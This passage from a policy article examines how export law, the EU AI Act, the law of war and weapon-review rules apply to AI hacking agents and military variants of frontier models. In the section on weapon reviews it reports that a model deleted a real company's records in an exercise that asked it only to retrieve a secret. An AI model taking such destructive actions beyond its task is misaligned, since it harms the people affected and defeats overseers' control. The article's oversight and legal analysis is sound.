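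EU law may go slightly further than American practice on hosted access, because its definition of an export includes making software or technology available electronically to people outside the EU. It is unclear whether this covers a model that stays on a server and returns only text. Updating the Wassenaar list would settle such questions for many countries at once, but its members decide by consensus, so Russia, which is a member, could block an update. China, where the strongest open-weight models come from, is not a member.

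### Where the EU's AI law stops

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the organisation involved is an army or a private contractor. A company could therefore sell a hacking agent to a European armed force without meeting the Act's requirements for that system.

The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. According to the Act's introductory text, a system sold for both civilian and military purposes must comply, and so must a military system later used for civilian work or law enforcement, such as a hacking agent that an army lends to the police.

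The same law treats offensive hacking as a major danger of civilian models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider of such a model must test it, including by attacking its safeguards, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Providers can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice. Its signatories must always assess four risks, one of which is cyber offence, including automated discovery of vulnerabilities and the generation of exploits.

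A developer may thus have to show European regulators how it keeps exploit skill from the public while selling another version built to use that skill. The Act can treat the two versions differently because it regulates products on the EU market, and the member states kept national security for themselves. According to its introductory text, international law is the more suitable framework for military AI.

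Military users may still benefit indirectly from the civilian duties, since the results of the tests required for a public model also hold for any variant with the same weights. The exclusion refers to AI "systems", while a separate chapter of the Act governs general-purpose models, so a developer that sells a model to civilians probably owes duties for it even when an army builds on it. Neither point applies to a model that a state trains for itself and never puts on the market.

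### A worm and a flood in wartime

The United States and most other governments accept that the law of war applies to cyber operations during an armed conflict, as it does to bombs. Its central rule, distinction, requires attackers to direct their attacks at military objectives and not at civilians or civilian objects. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, also bans indiscriminate attacks, including those not aimed at a specific military objective and those whose effects the attacker can't limit as the law requires. Under the rule of proportionality, even an attack on a proper target is illegal if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States never joined the protocol but accepts distinction and proportionality as binding custom.

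A worm that destroys data on every machine it reaches is clearly an indiscriminate weapon, because its author can't confine the damage to military computers. NotPetya behaved much like this. A worm like Stuxnet, which spread widely but had limited destructive effects, is easier to defend legally, though lawyers could still argue about the cost of removing it from everyone else's machines.

An AI-driven worm like the one Guan and colleagues built would be harder to defend under the law of war than Stuxnet. Stuxnet's developers could inspect the conditions that released its payload. A worm whose actions are generated by a model on each machine may behave properly in every test but differently on a network its testers did not anticipate. A commander would need a limit that does not depend on the model's output, such as a payload that works only on one type of equipment.

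For denial of service, the first question is whether the operation is an "attack" at all. The protocol defines attacks as acts of violence. The *Tallinn Manual*, an influential but unofficial guide to international law in cyberspace, counts a cyber operation as an attack if it can reasonably be expected to injure people or damage objects. On that view, flooding a newspaper's website with traffic for an afternoon would probably not qualify, so the ban on attacking civilian objects would not protect the newspaper. France takes a broader view and counts an operation as an attack if the target stops providing its service, even temporarily. The International Committee of the Red Cross also says that disabling a computer or network can be an attack.

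This disagreement matters for military models because much of what cyber units do is temporary disruption. On the narrower view, a military model could flood many civilian services with traffic without breaking the rule on distinction. Hospitals have stronger protection, since parties to a conflict must respect and protect medical services whether or not an operation counts as an attack. Flooding a military server may be lawful on either view, but planners should consider who else uses the same network and whose computers send the traffic, because a flood from hijacked machines may involve civilians in countries that have no part in the war.

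The law of war doesn't cover most state hacking, because most of it happens outside armed conflict or consists of espionage. Other rules, such as respect for sovereignty and the ban on coercive intervention in another state's affairs, apply in peacetime. But governments disagree about what those rules prohibit in cyberspace, and no general treaty bans spying.

### Reviewing a weapon that keeps changing

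Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The treaty doesn't specify how states should conduct this review, and it doesn't require them to publish it. The United States reviews new weapons under its own policy.

Reviewers first have to decide what counts as the weapon. If they review each exploit, an AI agent may write new ones faster than lawyers can read them. Reviewing the model instead could mean a new review for every update, and Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026. The most practical unit to review is probably the whole system, meaning the model, its tools, its monitoring and the limits on where it can act. Reviewers could then approve a range of uses and require a new review when a change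 might affect the system's behaviour.

Such reviews can include software. A 2011 US Air Force instruction required lawyers to review cyber capabilities meant to disrupt, damage or destroy an adversary's systems, but not tools meant only to gain access and collect data. That distinction is hard to apply to an AI agent, because an agent that breaks in to copy files has most of what it needs to delete them. Opus 4.7 deleted a real company's records in an exercise that asked it only to retrieve a secret.

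The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, expressly excludes autonomous cyberspace capabilities. For the weapons it covers, it requires designs that let commanders use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", realistic testing, and, in some cases, approval by senior officials. The exclusion is understandable for defensive software, which has to block an intrusion in milliseconds and can't wait for a senior official to approve each response. That reasoning doesn't apply to an agent that spends days inside a foreign network and could cut off a city's power. For such an agent, the public assurance of human control comes from statements such as Reid Novotny's.

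### Proposals for closing the gap

The simplest change to American policy would be to narrow that exclusion. The Pentagon could keep it for defensive tools on its own networks and apply the directive's testing and approval rules to agents that act on other people's systems. This would not need a treaty, and it would cover both open-weight models that Cyber Command adapts and products from suppliers.

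For civilian models, Anthropic wants its June commitments to lead to binding rules that apply equally to all frontier developers, and it accepts that a government should be able to block an unsafe release through a transparent legal process. This would be a clear improvement on private letters, though Anthropic also has an interest in rules that bind its competitors. A statute could define which capabilities need a licence, require the government to give its evidence, and let a court review the decision. It should also define whether access through a server counts as an export. The Remote Access Security Act addresses this question, but giving the government authority over remote access would not by itself stop it from singling out one company.

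The Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France started in 2024, is the main international effort on the trade in commercial intrusion tools and services, including spyware. Its 2025 code of practice recommends that participating states regulate that market, control exports, and keep their own use of such tools lawful and properly supervised. The code's idea of a commercial intrusion capability is broad enough to include a hosted model that writes exploits. But the code is voluntary, and many of the companies and governments that cause the most concern have no reason to join.

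The process is promising for military variants because it treats governments as customers as well as regulators. A participating state could buy only from suppliers that keep logs, test whether the agent stays within its targets, and refuse to resell the tool. These conditions would work best with companies that need the state's business, and would do little about a model that anyone can download.

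Talks on military AI have moved slowly. At a summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed a declaration calling for human responsibility, clear chains of command and thorough testing. The United States and China did not sign, and the declaration is not binding. The long-running United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva have concentrated on systems that use physical force. Under a separate set of voluntary UN norms, states should not damage critical infrastructure in peacetime and should try to prevent the spread of malicious software tools.

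A treaty banning offensive models would be very hard to verify, because an inspector who found a capable coding model on a military server could not tell from the weights alone how the army used it. States could more easily agree on conduct, for example by promising not to release self-spreading code without a technical limit on its damage, and not to let an agent attack hospitals or power systems without a commander's decision. Other countries could at least use the effects to judge whether such promises were kept, since victims can examine a worm after it reaches them.
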